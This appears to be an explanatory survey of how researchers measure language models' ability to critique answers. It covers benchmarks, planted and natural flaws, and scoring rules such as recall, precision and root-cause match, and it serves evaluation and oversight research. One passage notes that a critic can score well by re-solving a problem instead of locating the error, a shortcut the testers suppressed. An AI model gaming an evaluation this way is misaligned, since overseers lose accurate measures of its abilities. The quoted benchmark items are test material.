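# Measuring how well language models critique

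## What a critique is and what can be measured

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer. Researchers now train and test large language models to write critiques. A model used this way, called a critic, receives a question and an answer to it, and returns a few sentences on the answer's faults, often with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer is flawed. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Depending on the task, a flaw might be a reasoning error in a maths problem, a syntax error in a program or a missing fact in a summary.

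Much of the interest in this skill comes from the need to supervise models on work that people find hard to check. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and a rater who misses a bug in a large program rewards the model for an answer that only looks good. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) proposes using a critic to point out faults, so that a person only has to confirm that they are real, which is usually easier than finding them. In OpenAI's experiment, people who saw model-written critiques caught a deliberately hidden flaw in a summary 45% of the time, against 27% for people who worked alone. OpenAI concedes that summaries are not hard for people to evaluate, so the result is a proof of concept. Another reason for the interest is that a model that finds the faults in its own drafts could repair them with little human help, though Luo and colleagues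 add that this autonomy might weaken human oversight.

### One wrong answer and several critiques of it

Luo and colleagues give a school word problem that shows what a critic has to do. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4.00 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer. Heather buys two packs with a $2.00 coupon, and the question asks what each razor costs in cents. PaLM-2-L, a large Google language model, answered 75. It subtracted the coupon from $8, the full price of two packs, and divided the remaining $6 by eight razors. But the second pack is free, so Heather pays $2 after the coupon, or 25 cents for each razor.

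The researchers then gave PaLM-2-L the question and the answer, with a few worked examples, and told it to analyse the answer before judging it. According to the critique, the answer handled the coupon correctly, but the second pack was free, so Heather paid for only one. The recomputed price was 25 cents, and the final verdict was "incorrect".

A worse critic might write: "The student took off the coupon only once. With two packs Heather saves $4.00, so she pays $4.00 and each razor costs 50 cents. The answer is incorrect." The verdict is right, so a test that scores only verdicts would give this critic the same mark as PaLM-2-L. But the reason is wrong, because Heather has only one coupon. A reported problem that does not exist is called an invented flaw, and anyone who followed this critique would replace one wrong price with another. Another critic might complain that the answer should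 read "75 cents" instead of "75", which is a nitpick, a true but unimportant complaint.

Real models produce critiques like the imagined one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two model-written judgements that both prefer the correct one of two responses. The first judgement identifies the conversion error that makes the other response wrong. The second accepts the wrong result as factually correct and bases its preference largely on presentation.

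Luo and colleagues score only the verdict, because earlier work found that sound reasoning and right conclusions go together. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked that assumption on a later benchmark that shares the name CriticBench with Luo's. Human evaluators found that 81.3% of the critiques had the right verdict, but 26.0% of all the critiques had the right verdict and were still poor, so nearly a third of the critiques that verdict-scoring would pass were bad. The figure may not carry over to Luo's test, which uses different questions and models, but it is large enough that a claim about critique skill should not rest on verdicts alone.

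### Noticing, locating, explaining and fixing

A test of critique may check any or all of four separate skills: noticing a flaw, locating it, explaining it and fixing it. In the razor problem, noticing means judging that 75 is wrong. Locating, or localisation, means naming the step, line or claim where the flaw lies, here the line where Heather pays for both packs. Explaining means saying why that line is wrong, which is that the second pack is free. Fixing means arriving at 25.

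*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was early in scoring the stages of a critique separately. It pairs problems from GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems that also supplied the razor question, with 2,999 model-written solutions, about half of them flawed. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution and explained the error. A model earned credit for its explanation only if it had also picked the right step, so scores could not rise from one stage to the next. GPT-4-Turbo located the first error in 48.8% of the flawed solutions and also explained it in 46.3%. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, located 29.1% and explained 15.0%. GPT-4-Turbo could therefore explain nearly all the errors it located, whereas Llama3-8B could explain only about half of those it located.

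More recent models still do worse at the later stages of a critique. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on longer mathematical solutions. They judged correctness accurately less than 65% of the time, did worse at locating the error and identifying its type, and did worst at proposing a repair. An older model, GPT-4o, labelled which steps were wrong, so some of the apparent failures to locate errors may be due to faulty labels.

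Where fixing falls in that ranking depends on the test. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, found that models struggled to locate mistakes in reasoning but corrected them well once told where the mistake was. Kuang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model had to propose a next step that fits a valid way of correcting the solution, and they graded the proposal itself. In both studies, models had difficulty locating mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that this difficulty persists even when the model can read a correct solution alongside the flawed one.

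A critic need not go through the four steps in order. A model can ignore the 75-cent answer, solve the razor problem from scratch, get 25 and write "incorrect, it should be 25". It has then noticed and fixed the error without finding where the answer went wrong. Tang and colleagues score a critique by the correction that follows it, so a model could score well by taking this shortcut. They tuned their instructions and added a check afterwards to suppress it.

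Among tests that score the explanation, the strictest common rule is the root-cause match, which gives credit only when the critique identifies the actual flaw. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies this rule to planted flaws, which are errors put into an answer on purpose so that the tester knows what there is to find. Its grader, a language model, is instructed to give no credit for a generic statement that one answer is better or for naming an error other than the planted one. By this rule, PaLM-2-L's critique of the razor answer would pass and the coupon critique would fail. The razor error is a natural flaw, meaning that the answer's author made it unintentionally. Somebody has to work out what a natural flaw is before critiques of it can be graded this way.

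### Critiquing one's own answers

The razor case is an example of self-critique, because PaLM-2-L wrote both the answer and the critique. In cross-critique, a model critiques an answer it didn't write. Tang and colleagues explain that a tester can collect answers for cross-critique once and show the same set to every critic, whereas in self-critique each model first has to generate its own. Two models' self-critique scores are therefore based on different answers, and a strong model may get a harder set to criticise because its remaining mistakes are subtler.

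Luo and colleagues suggest that self-critique may be difficult because a model has to see a flaw it has just committed. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. The razor problem suggests another explanation for how a model could catch its own mistake. Luo and colleagues drew 64 answers from each model to each maths question, and on this one PaLM-2-L gave the right answer 0.93 times as often as its most frequent wrong one. It could solve the problem but did not do so every time, and a second look gave it another chance. A second look is less likely to help when the wrong answer comes from a false belief that the model still holds.

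### Six linked tasks

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the study behind OpenAI's summary, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) divide critique into six tasks and train each model on all of them together.

| Task | The model receives | The model produces | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a question | an answer | base task |
| Judge the answer | question, answer | yes or no: does it contain flaws? | critiqueability |
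| Critique | question, answer | a critique | critique |
| Judge the critique | question, answer, critique | yes or no: is it valid and helpful? | helpfulness |
| Revise with a critique | question, answer, critique | a new answer | conditional refinement |
| Revise without one | question, answer | a new answer | direct refinement |

One of their examples illustrates most of the items in the list. The passage is a story told by a subject of a king who turns out to be Steve, the hero of the video game Minecraft, and the task is to summarize the setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. It is labeled as flawed, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. That critique is labeled as helpful, and the revision adds the game's name.

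Separating the tasks lets researchers compare abilities that a single score would combine. Judging an answer requires discrimination, which means telling good answers from bad ones without explaining why. Saunders and colleagues measure discrimination and critiquing on the same scale, and call the amount by which discrimination exceeds critiquing the critique-discrimination gap, or CD gap. A wide gap would suggest that the model recognises some flaws that it does not put into words. Because one model learns all six tasks, it has the same knowledge when it answers as when it critiques. Direct revision, in which the model revises its answer without a critique, is the baseline for revision with one. If both improve the answer equally, the critique has contributed nothing.

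In the critique task, Saunders and colleagues force the model to produce a complaint even when the answer is perfect. This affects how to read the results, because any complaint about a perfect answer is spurious. They use the model's judgement of the answer to decide whether to ask for a critique, and its judgement of the critique to separate good critiques from bad ones. The model gives both judgements as a probability of "yes", so they can be used to rank answers and critiques as well as to give a verdict on each.

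### Summaries and puzzles with exact checkers

Most of the study's results come from topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote over 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and the web. They typically included a topic that the passage did not cover, for which the correct answer is empty. They then criticised model-written summaries, making one specific point per critique, and graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. For many critiques they also recorded whether the fault was missing information (coverage), false information (accuracy) or confusing writing (coherence). An answer counted as flawless if the contractor had no criticism of it.

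That last convention is a weakness, since a flaw that the contractor overlooked leaves no trace in the labels. When contractors compared critiques with one another they agreed only about 75% of the time, no better than when they compared the summaries themselves. Saunders and colleagues therefore added four synthetic tasks for which a short hand-written program can decide whether an answer, or a critique of it, is correct:

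- Adding two six-digit numbers. A valid critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one.
- 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. A valid critique quotes a clause that fails.
- Putting a list of words in alphabetical order. A valid critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order.
- Answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, drawn from a reading-comprehension set called RACE. A valid critique names a question with a wrong answer and supplies the right one.

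This exactness limits which tasks can be used. The researchers chose tasks in which a critique is easier to check than the answer, and they admit that many real questions lack this property. They give the example of how to solve climate change, where assessing a critique may require economics as hard as the original question.

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability for the summaries. These could not be compared directly by size, partly because they had learned from different text, so the researchers ordered them by loss, a measure of how badly each model predicted human-written examples it had not seen in training. They use "larger" to mean lower loss. All five models learned summarisation from the same examples. On the synthetic tasks, each model learned to criticise from answers it had produced itself, so differences between small and large models on those tasks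 may partly reflect different training data.

### Three families of measure

Researchers score critics in three broad ways. Some give the critic answers with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. Others check whether its critiques agree with the judgement of human experts. A third group tests whether a revision or a human reviewer's decision gets better once the critique is available.

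The first of these relies on recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision, the share of the critic's reports that are real flaws. A critic that objected to the razor answer over both the free pack and the coupon would have full recall, because it found the only flaw, but just 50% precision. A critic can raise its recall by complaining about everything, but this lowers its precision. How much it lowers precision depends partly on the tester, who has to decide whether a nitpick about "75" and "75 cents" counts as a real flaw.

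## Choosing the flawed answers a critic is tested on

A tester who wants to count the flaws a critic finds can use planted flaws or natural ones. Planting a flaw gives the tester an exact record of at least one flaw in the answer, but the planted flaw may be a mistake that no model would make. Natural flaws are realistic, but the test can include only those that somebody has noticed. The same critic can score several times higher on one kind of flaw than on the other.

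### Bugs that contractors plant in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call their way of planting flaws "tampering". They were training CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews Python code, and took their material from the questions and answers that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account. Each of them worked through four steps:

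1. Edit a model-written answer to introduce one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug in writing, as if reporting it in a code review.
3. Run an existing critic on the edited code and check that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. Rank four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions, and judge whether each critique mentions each planted bug.

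The researchers kept some of the tampered code out of training and used it as a test set, which they call Human Inserted Bugs.

One question in the study asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. GPT-4's answer has a natural flaw. It checks only that the file's path begins with those characters, so files in a neighbouring folder called /safedir-old would also pass. A contractor could plant the same flaw by loosening the check in a stricter answer, and might then write, "This compares only the start of the path, so files in a folder with a similar name get through."

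Unedited answers would have been more realistic, but McAleese and colleagues expected that many would contain no serious fault and that contractors might misjudge critiques of them. Contractors may be unable to check an obscure complaint or notice what a critique leaves out, and a critique's style can sway them. When a bug is already recorded, contractors only have to judge whether the critique mentions it. They agreed with one another more often on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

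### What the one-in-three check does to the score

If a critic catches a certain bug with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time passes the check only 27% of the time, while one that it catches 30% of the time passes 97% of the time. If contractors wrote equal numbers of both kinds, the critic would catch 60% of all the bugs but only about 43% of those that passed the check.

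Another critic would probably lose less from this filtering, because it has different weak spots and some of the discarded bugs would have been hard for it. A set filtered against ChatGPT is therefore likely to make ChatGPT look worse than it is in a comparison with a newer critic. It is unclear how much this affects OpenAI's results, because McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the check and updated the contractors' critic twice. Much of the training data was checked against ChatGPT, and much of it against an early CriticGPT. They report that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. A tester who wants hard bugs can reduce the bias by filtering against a critic that is not in the comparison.

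### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

The same study's second test set, Human Detected Bugs, consists of programming tasks from ordinary ChatGPT training where a rater gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| | Human Inserted Bugs | Human Detected Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | a contractor's deliberate edit | the model's own mistake |
| Severity | higher on average | lower on average |
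| Difficulty for people | harder; fewer human critiques are comprehensive | easier; more human critiques are comprehensive |
| Realism | quite different from models' usual errors | real model errors, but only those a rater noticed |
| Filter | an existing critic, loosely enforced | the person who first rated the answer |

As McAleese and colleagues point out, a person had already caught every detected bug once. The set therefore leaves out the bugs that raters overlook, where a critic would be most useful. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) suggests how much this matters. It tested code-review agents on bugs that people found before a change went into a project and on bugs they found only afterwards. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs found before and 64.2% of those found after. Since people eventually found even the later bugs, the agent might do worse still on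 bugs that nobody has found.

People and models also notice different flaws. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs reported by coding agents with bugs fixed by a project's maintainers. Of the bugs the maintainers fixed, 10.8% appeared only in a specific environment, against 4.7% of those the agents reported. The agents more often reported logic errors that make a program subtly wrong. They would get no credit for many of these on a test set made only of bugs that people had found.

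CriticGPT learned mainly from tampered code, so Human Inserted Bugs also resembles its training data. Relative to ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did better on the inserted bugs than on the detected ones. McAleese and colleagues say this is because it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A critic trained on planted flaws needs to be tested on natural ones to show that it has learned to review code in general.

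### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues had used the same idea on text two years earlier. They asked contractors to write summaries that were clearly and severely flawed, but in ways a reader would take a long time to notice. Some summaries contradicted a part of the passage that was hard to find, or a fact that the passage only implied. Others left out an important detail that a reader could easily overlook. The contractors also recorded the intended flaws as critiques, usually one per summary.

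For each question, the researchers also had an honest summary by the same contractor and a summary by the model, so reviewers could not assume that a human-written summary was misleading. After the reviewers wrote their critiques, the contractor who wrote the misleading summary checked whether any of them covered the intended flaw and judged whether the rest were valid. Without the record of the intended flaw, the researchers could not have distinguished reviewers who found real faults from those whom the model had misled into reporting false ones.

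Relying on the author to judge whether a critique found the flaw is a weak point in this design. In OpenAI's later study, contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. An author may be similarly generous to a critique that comes close to the flaw they had in mind, and a second judge would guard against that.

### Natural errors with automatic labels

Planting takes people's time. Luo and colleagues avoided it by choosing questions whose answers a program can check. They had PaLM-2 models of several sizes answer each maths problem and each general-knowledge question 64 times, and each programming task 100 times. This gave 780,000 responses, which the program labelled by comparing numbers, by looking up the right choice or by running tests on the code. The filter that followed had several parts:

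- For each question and each model, they kept one right and one wrong answer, which left about 15,000. They drew the wrong one from the responses that gave the most common wrong answer. If 50 of 100 responses are right, 40 say y and 10 say z, the draw is from the 40. For code, they drew from the programs that passed the most tests but failed at least one.
- Within these groups they favoured long reasoning. A long correct solution is less likely to be right by luck, and a long wrong one is more convincing.
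- They dropped the responses of the two smallest models, which were very poor.
- They kept questions of middling difficulty, judged by the ratio of right answers to the most common wrong one (0.93 for the razor problem). For maths the ratio had to lie between about 0.35 and 1.41.

The resulting test has 3,234 responses, exactly half of them correct. The researchers had only 164 programming tasks, so they removed the easy ones but kept the very hard ones, which may make the programming part of the test harder than the others.

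Critics are less accurate on such a set than they would be on everyday answers. Luo and colleagues ran critics on the questions before the last filter and found that critics judged answers more accurately when the model was more certain about the question. Removing the questions on which models are certain therefore lowers the score. The filter also depends on which answers PaLM-2 tends to give. A PaLM-2 critic may well accept a wrong answer that PaLM-2 gives repeatedly, so the test could be harder for PaLM-2 critics than for critics from other model families.

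Natural errors also vary with the question. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the mistakes models make on ClassEval, a purpose-made programming benchmark, with those they make on code from real projects. On ClassEval, 71.8% of the errors were failed checks on a program's result. In the real projects, models more often used an attribute that an object did not have, or the wrong type of data.

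An automatic label also records only that an answer is wrong, not where or why, so it can be used only to test a critic's verdicts. The checker that produces the label may also be faulty. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of several benchmarks for AI agents and confirmed its findings by running them. In one benchmark, 27 of 82 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 45 published tasks, 35 of them because the software counted skipped tests as passes. These benchmarks test agents, not critics, but a critic test built on such checkers would inherit their mistakes and penalize critics for correct verdicts.

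*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models as reviewers of hardware code, shows how misleading this can be. Before an audit of the simulations used to decide whether a design works, most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator, which looked like a blind spot.

Experts can label the answers instead. For *OptArgus* (2026), thirteen models turned the same 484 problems into mathematical optimisation models, and experts in the field labelled the 6,292 results. Harder problems would have cost considerably more to label, and this expense tends to keep test sets of naturally occurring errors easy.

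### Flaws that models insert and errors that authors admit

Having a model plant the flaws is much cheaper. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, put 1,164 contradictions into 257 published AI papers this way. In an early attempt, they had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of these were claims in the abstract and others were trivial details. They then had a model draw a graph of each paper, with its main claims at the centre and evidence and implementation details further out. They contradicted one point at each distance from the centre, so they could score severe and minor flaws separately. Critics found the flaws near the main claims more often.

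Inserted flaws need checking before use. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) report that models commonly insert bugs that are too simple or leave the program unchanged. For *FormalRx* (2026), a model wrote 70,000 flawed translations of mathematical statements into formal code. About 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 passed a second model's check that the error was of the recorded type. Even well-formed flaws can vary in difficulty depending on which model wrote them. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of altered papers, GPT-5's errors were generally harder to identify than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

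Models can also produce flaws without being told to. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) has GPT-4o insert errors into data-science programs and has the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B write programs, which often fail without any inserted errors. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that a coding agent inserts on request with bugs that it makes by accident while adding a feature. The requested bugs were less varied and typically far simpler than real ones, and the accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models tested.

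In narrow subjects, planted errors can closely imitate a model's real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication mistake, went back to the point just before the mistake, and used a program to generate 10,000 errors there. These included nearly all of the model's real mistakes. The study was about training, but the same check would also work for any test with planted flaws.

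Teo and colleagues took another kind of natural flaw from papers that their authors had withdrawn with a comment on what was wrong. These flaws are real and serious, and the authors already acknowledge them. But the comments can be very brief, such as one that says only that the paper has a flaw in Lemma 9. A critique that doubted the correctness of Lemma 9 did not count as an exact match, so the researchers added a lenient score for critiques that raise a similar problem.

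### How far planted and natural flaws differ

The review system that Teo and colleagues built found more than 70% of the planted contradictions of main claims, but on the withdrawn papers it found 26% of the errors by the lenient score and 16% by the strict one. Planting may not explain all of this drop. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, whereas the system was made for machine-learning papers, and contradictions of main claims were the easiest planted errors to find.

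*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of automated code review, reports an even larger drop. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.847 on synthetic bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic bugs were inserted one at a time, were of familiar kinds and had a median length of five lines. The real bugs had none of these properties, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences caused the drop.

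*RTLReviewBench* makes a cleaner comparison because it uses the same hardware designs for both kinds of bug. Twelve models reviewed designs containing a real bug made by a language model, and the same designs with one planted change, such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). This gap is much smaller than the fall from 0.847 to 0.066, which suggests that much of that fall came from the size and variety of the real code.

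Planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones. People had more trouble catching the bugs OpenAI's contractors planted than natural bugs, because the contractors wrote them to be subtle. The difficulty of a planted flaw is largely up to the tester. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each, and found them in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The one flaw it missed was the reversal of the weakest effect among those the researchers reversed. If they had planted more flaws of that size, the detection rate would probably have been lower. The three runs on each prediction model always agreed, so the study effectively had 24 observations.

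### Building a usable test set

A test needs sound answers as controls, to expose a critic that rejects everything. The models in *RTLReviewBench* caught 94% of the real bugs but rejected 22% of the correct designs. The tester should set the share of flawed answers and report it, because it affects how often a critic's rejections are right. At those rates, 81% of the rejections would be right if half of the designs were flawed, but only 32% if one in ten were. An advantage of an even split, as in Luo and colleagues' set, is that a critic that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

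The control answers must actually be free of flaws. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, and had people review the cases where it reported a problem. The reviewers agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rating without critiques produced a similar downgrade for only 6%.

Critics should not be able to detect planted flaws by their style. A passage that a contractor or a model has edited may read differently from the text around it, and *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that critics might rely on such differences. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their contradictions. The readers thought that only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. McAleese and colleagues trained models to say whether somebody had tampered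 with a piece of code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did better. The small models' failure suggests that the tampering left few superficial traces, because a model too weak to understand the bug could succeed only by using such traces. The larger models may have done better because they found the bugs. Testers can also have contractors make harmless edits to the controls, so that signs of editing no longer point to a flaw.

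An answer with a planted flaw often has other flaws too. Reviewers of the misleading summaries found roughly one further valid fault for every four or five summaries, and *Beyond Single Bugs* acknowledges that it counts genuine bugs in the original code as false alarms. Leaving such flaws unrecorded can make precision look far too low. In *PROBE*, only about 7% of the agents' reports matched a bug on record, although 85% were valid. Measuring precision therefore requires somebody to judge the reports that match no recorded flaw. If there is no money for that, recall of the recorded flaws is safer to report.

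Finally, the test may have been in the critic's training data. Luo and colleagues took their questions from public collections, so the solutions may have been in the training data too. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, searches the web for test items, and *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* separates code written before a model's training cut-off from code written after it. A newly planted flaw is unlikely to be in the training data, but the sound original may be, and a critic with access to it could find the flaw by comparing the two. Withdrawn papers are a more direct risk because the author's comment is online. Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search when testing it on withdrawn papers.

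## Scoring whether a critic finds the flaw

Once a tester has a set of flawed and sound answers, they next decide what counts as finding a flaw. Verdict accuracy is the loosest rule, localisation is stricter, and root-cause match is the strictest.

The coupon critique of the razor answer passes the first rule and fails the last. It may also pass on localisation. If the answer subtracts the coupon in the same line that charges Heather for both packs, the critique points to the right line but gives the wrong reason.

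### A worked example

Suppose a critic reviews 50 flawed answers and 50 sound ones. It flags 40 of the flawed answers and 20 of the sound ones. It names the real flaw in 24 of the 40 flawed answers it flags.

| Score | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | flawed answers flagged ÷ all flawed answers | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Precision | flawed answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
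| Verdict accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all answers | (40 + 30) ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Accuracy on sound answers | sound answers passed ÷ all sound answers | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed answers (a) and on sound ones (b) | 2ab ÷ (a + b) | 0.96 ÷ 1.4 = 69% |
| Root-cause recall | flawed answers whose real flaw the critique names ÷ all flawed answers | 24 ÷ 50 = 48% |
| Root-cause precision | flags that name the real flaw ÷ all answers flagged | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |

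These scores count answers, so an answer with three flaws counts as caught if the critic flags it at all. A tester with a record of every flaw can count flaws instead, which gives a lower score to a critic that stops after the first one.

The 32-point gap between recall and root-cause recall comes from 16 answers that the critic flagged for the wrong reason. The critic's false positive rate can account for most of them. It flags 40% of sound answers, so at the same rate we would expect it to flag about 10 of the 26 flawed answers whose flaw it missed.

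The effect of the share of flawed answers on precision, seen earlier with the hardware designs, follows a formula. If a share s of the answers is flawed, and the critic flags a share r of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = sr ÷ (sr + (1 − s)f).

Here r is 80% and f is 40%. If only one answer in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 answers the critic flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 360 of the 900 sound ones, and precision falls from 67% to about 18%. The critic names a real flaw in only 48 of those 440 flags, or 11%. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, gives a realistic share of flawed items. It found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. At that rate of 31%, the critic's precision would be about 48%. Its recall and its accuracy on sound answers would not change with the share of flawed answers, as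 long as the answers were no harder to judge.

### Accuracy on sound and on flawed answers

The table includes the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones because it exposes critics that favour one verdict. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write a critique after each step of its own reasoning. After training on example critiques written by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones, averaged over five sets of maths problems. On a set where nine in ten answers are right, that critic would have a verdict accuracy of 90%. The ordinary average of its two accuracies is 55%, but the harmonic mean is 20.0% because it stays close to the lower of the two.

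The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict on its final answer was right. After this training, the model accepted 89.8% of the correct answers and caught 42.6% of the wrong ones, and the harmonic mean rose to 56.1%. Each version of the model judged its own answers, so the harmonic means before and after this training come from different sets of answers. Xu and colleagues also report a score of 67.4% for verdicts on single steps, but GPT-5-mini labeled the steps, whereas a program can check final answers.

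Xu and colleagues call this harmonic mean F1, but F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the two can give very different scores. If half the answers in a set are flawed, a critic that flags every answer has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 67% by the usual formula. It scores 0 by Xu and colleagues' formula because it passes no sound answers. The critic in the worked example scores 73% by the usual formula, only a little higher than the critic that flags everything. F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

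### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the harmonic mean to error localisation. The critic reads a maths solution divided into numbered steps and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. On a flawed solution, it earns credit only for naming the exact step. If the critic in the worked example had named the right step in 24 of the 50 flawed answers, its accuracy on them would fall from 80% to 48%, and its harmonic mean would be 53%.

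The test uses only the earliest error because experts could disagree about whether later steps count as errors. For example, if one step gives x = 2 when x is 3, the next steps may be correct algebra applied to a wrong number.

Experts can disagree even about where the earliest error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, and added a fourth and a fifth if needed until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached this agreement. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions were presumably the most ambiguous, so critics probably score better on the remaining 3,400 than they would on the full set.

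Even among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to GSM8K's school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A critic that finds these errors would lose precision if the labels depended only on the final answer, as they do in Luo and colleagues' set.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did better than GPT-4o. *GPRM* (2026) still compares against GPT-4o, listing it at 61.9 overall. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also uses the same formula, but to test a model that writes no critique. After each step, the model outputs a probability that the reasoning is still valid, and the first step where this falls below 0.5 is taken as the predicted error. A different cut-off would give a different score for the same model.

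Some of these scores may reflect guessing. Errors in ProcessBench mostly come near the start, often within the first four steps of the easier problems, so a critic that names an early step will sometimes be right by chance. Errors tend to come in the middle in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to harder, open-ended problems. Human graders judged 58% of its 1,860 steps correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct, so a critic that rejected all 72 without reading them would have a verdict accuracy of 94%.

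Scores for single steps can also hide failures to locate the error. If one step in ten is wrong and the critic blames the step next to it, it has still judged eight steps correctly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests critics on the records of AI agents that use tools, and reports both the share of steps judged correctly and the share of records in which the critic found the first error. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score on single steps was 2.9% lower on a harder set of tasks than on an easier one, but its score on first errors was 16.8% lower.

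### Finding every error in long reasoning

Recent models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, making several errors and correcting some of them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 such texts on maths, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each text into sections, about 16 on average, and annotators with graduate degrees marked the ones that contained errors. A critic has to list every section that contains an error. Its scores are recall, precision and F1, computed for each text and then averaged over all texts.

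| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |

These critics have similar precision but very different recall. Recall divided by precision gives roughly the number of sections a critic flags for each one that is really wrong, which is about 1.5 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.9 for o1-preview. Much of GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore comes from flagging more sections. Some of the lead must have another cause, because o1-preview also has lower precision, and a critic that was only more cautious should have higher precision.

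DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview are reasoning models, built to work through a problem at length before answering. He and colleagues concluded that such models had no advantage as critics, but newer evidence suggests otherwise. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) ran reasoning models on the test that Tyen and colleagues had used to show that models struggle to locate mistakes. The reasoning models beat ordinary models of similar and even larger size, and came close to the maximum score on some tasks. The two studies used different tests and different models, so DeltaBench may still be hard for newer critics, but its ranking of reasoning models below GPT-4-turbo is probably out of date.

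He and colleagues also found that most critics did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A test made up mostly of calculation errors would therefore overstate a critic's general ability to find flaws. Critics may also do worse on their own reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 did, with an F1 of 33% on other models' reasoning and 21% on its own.

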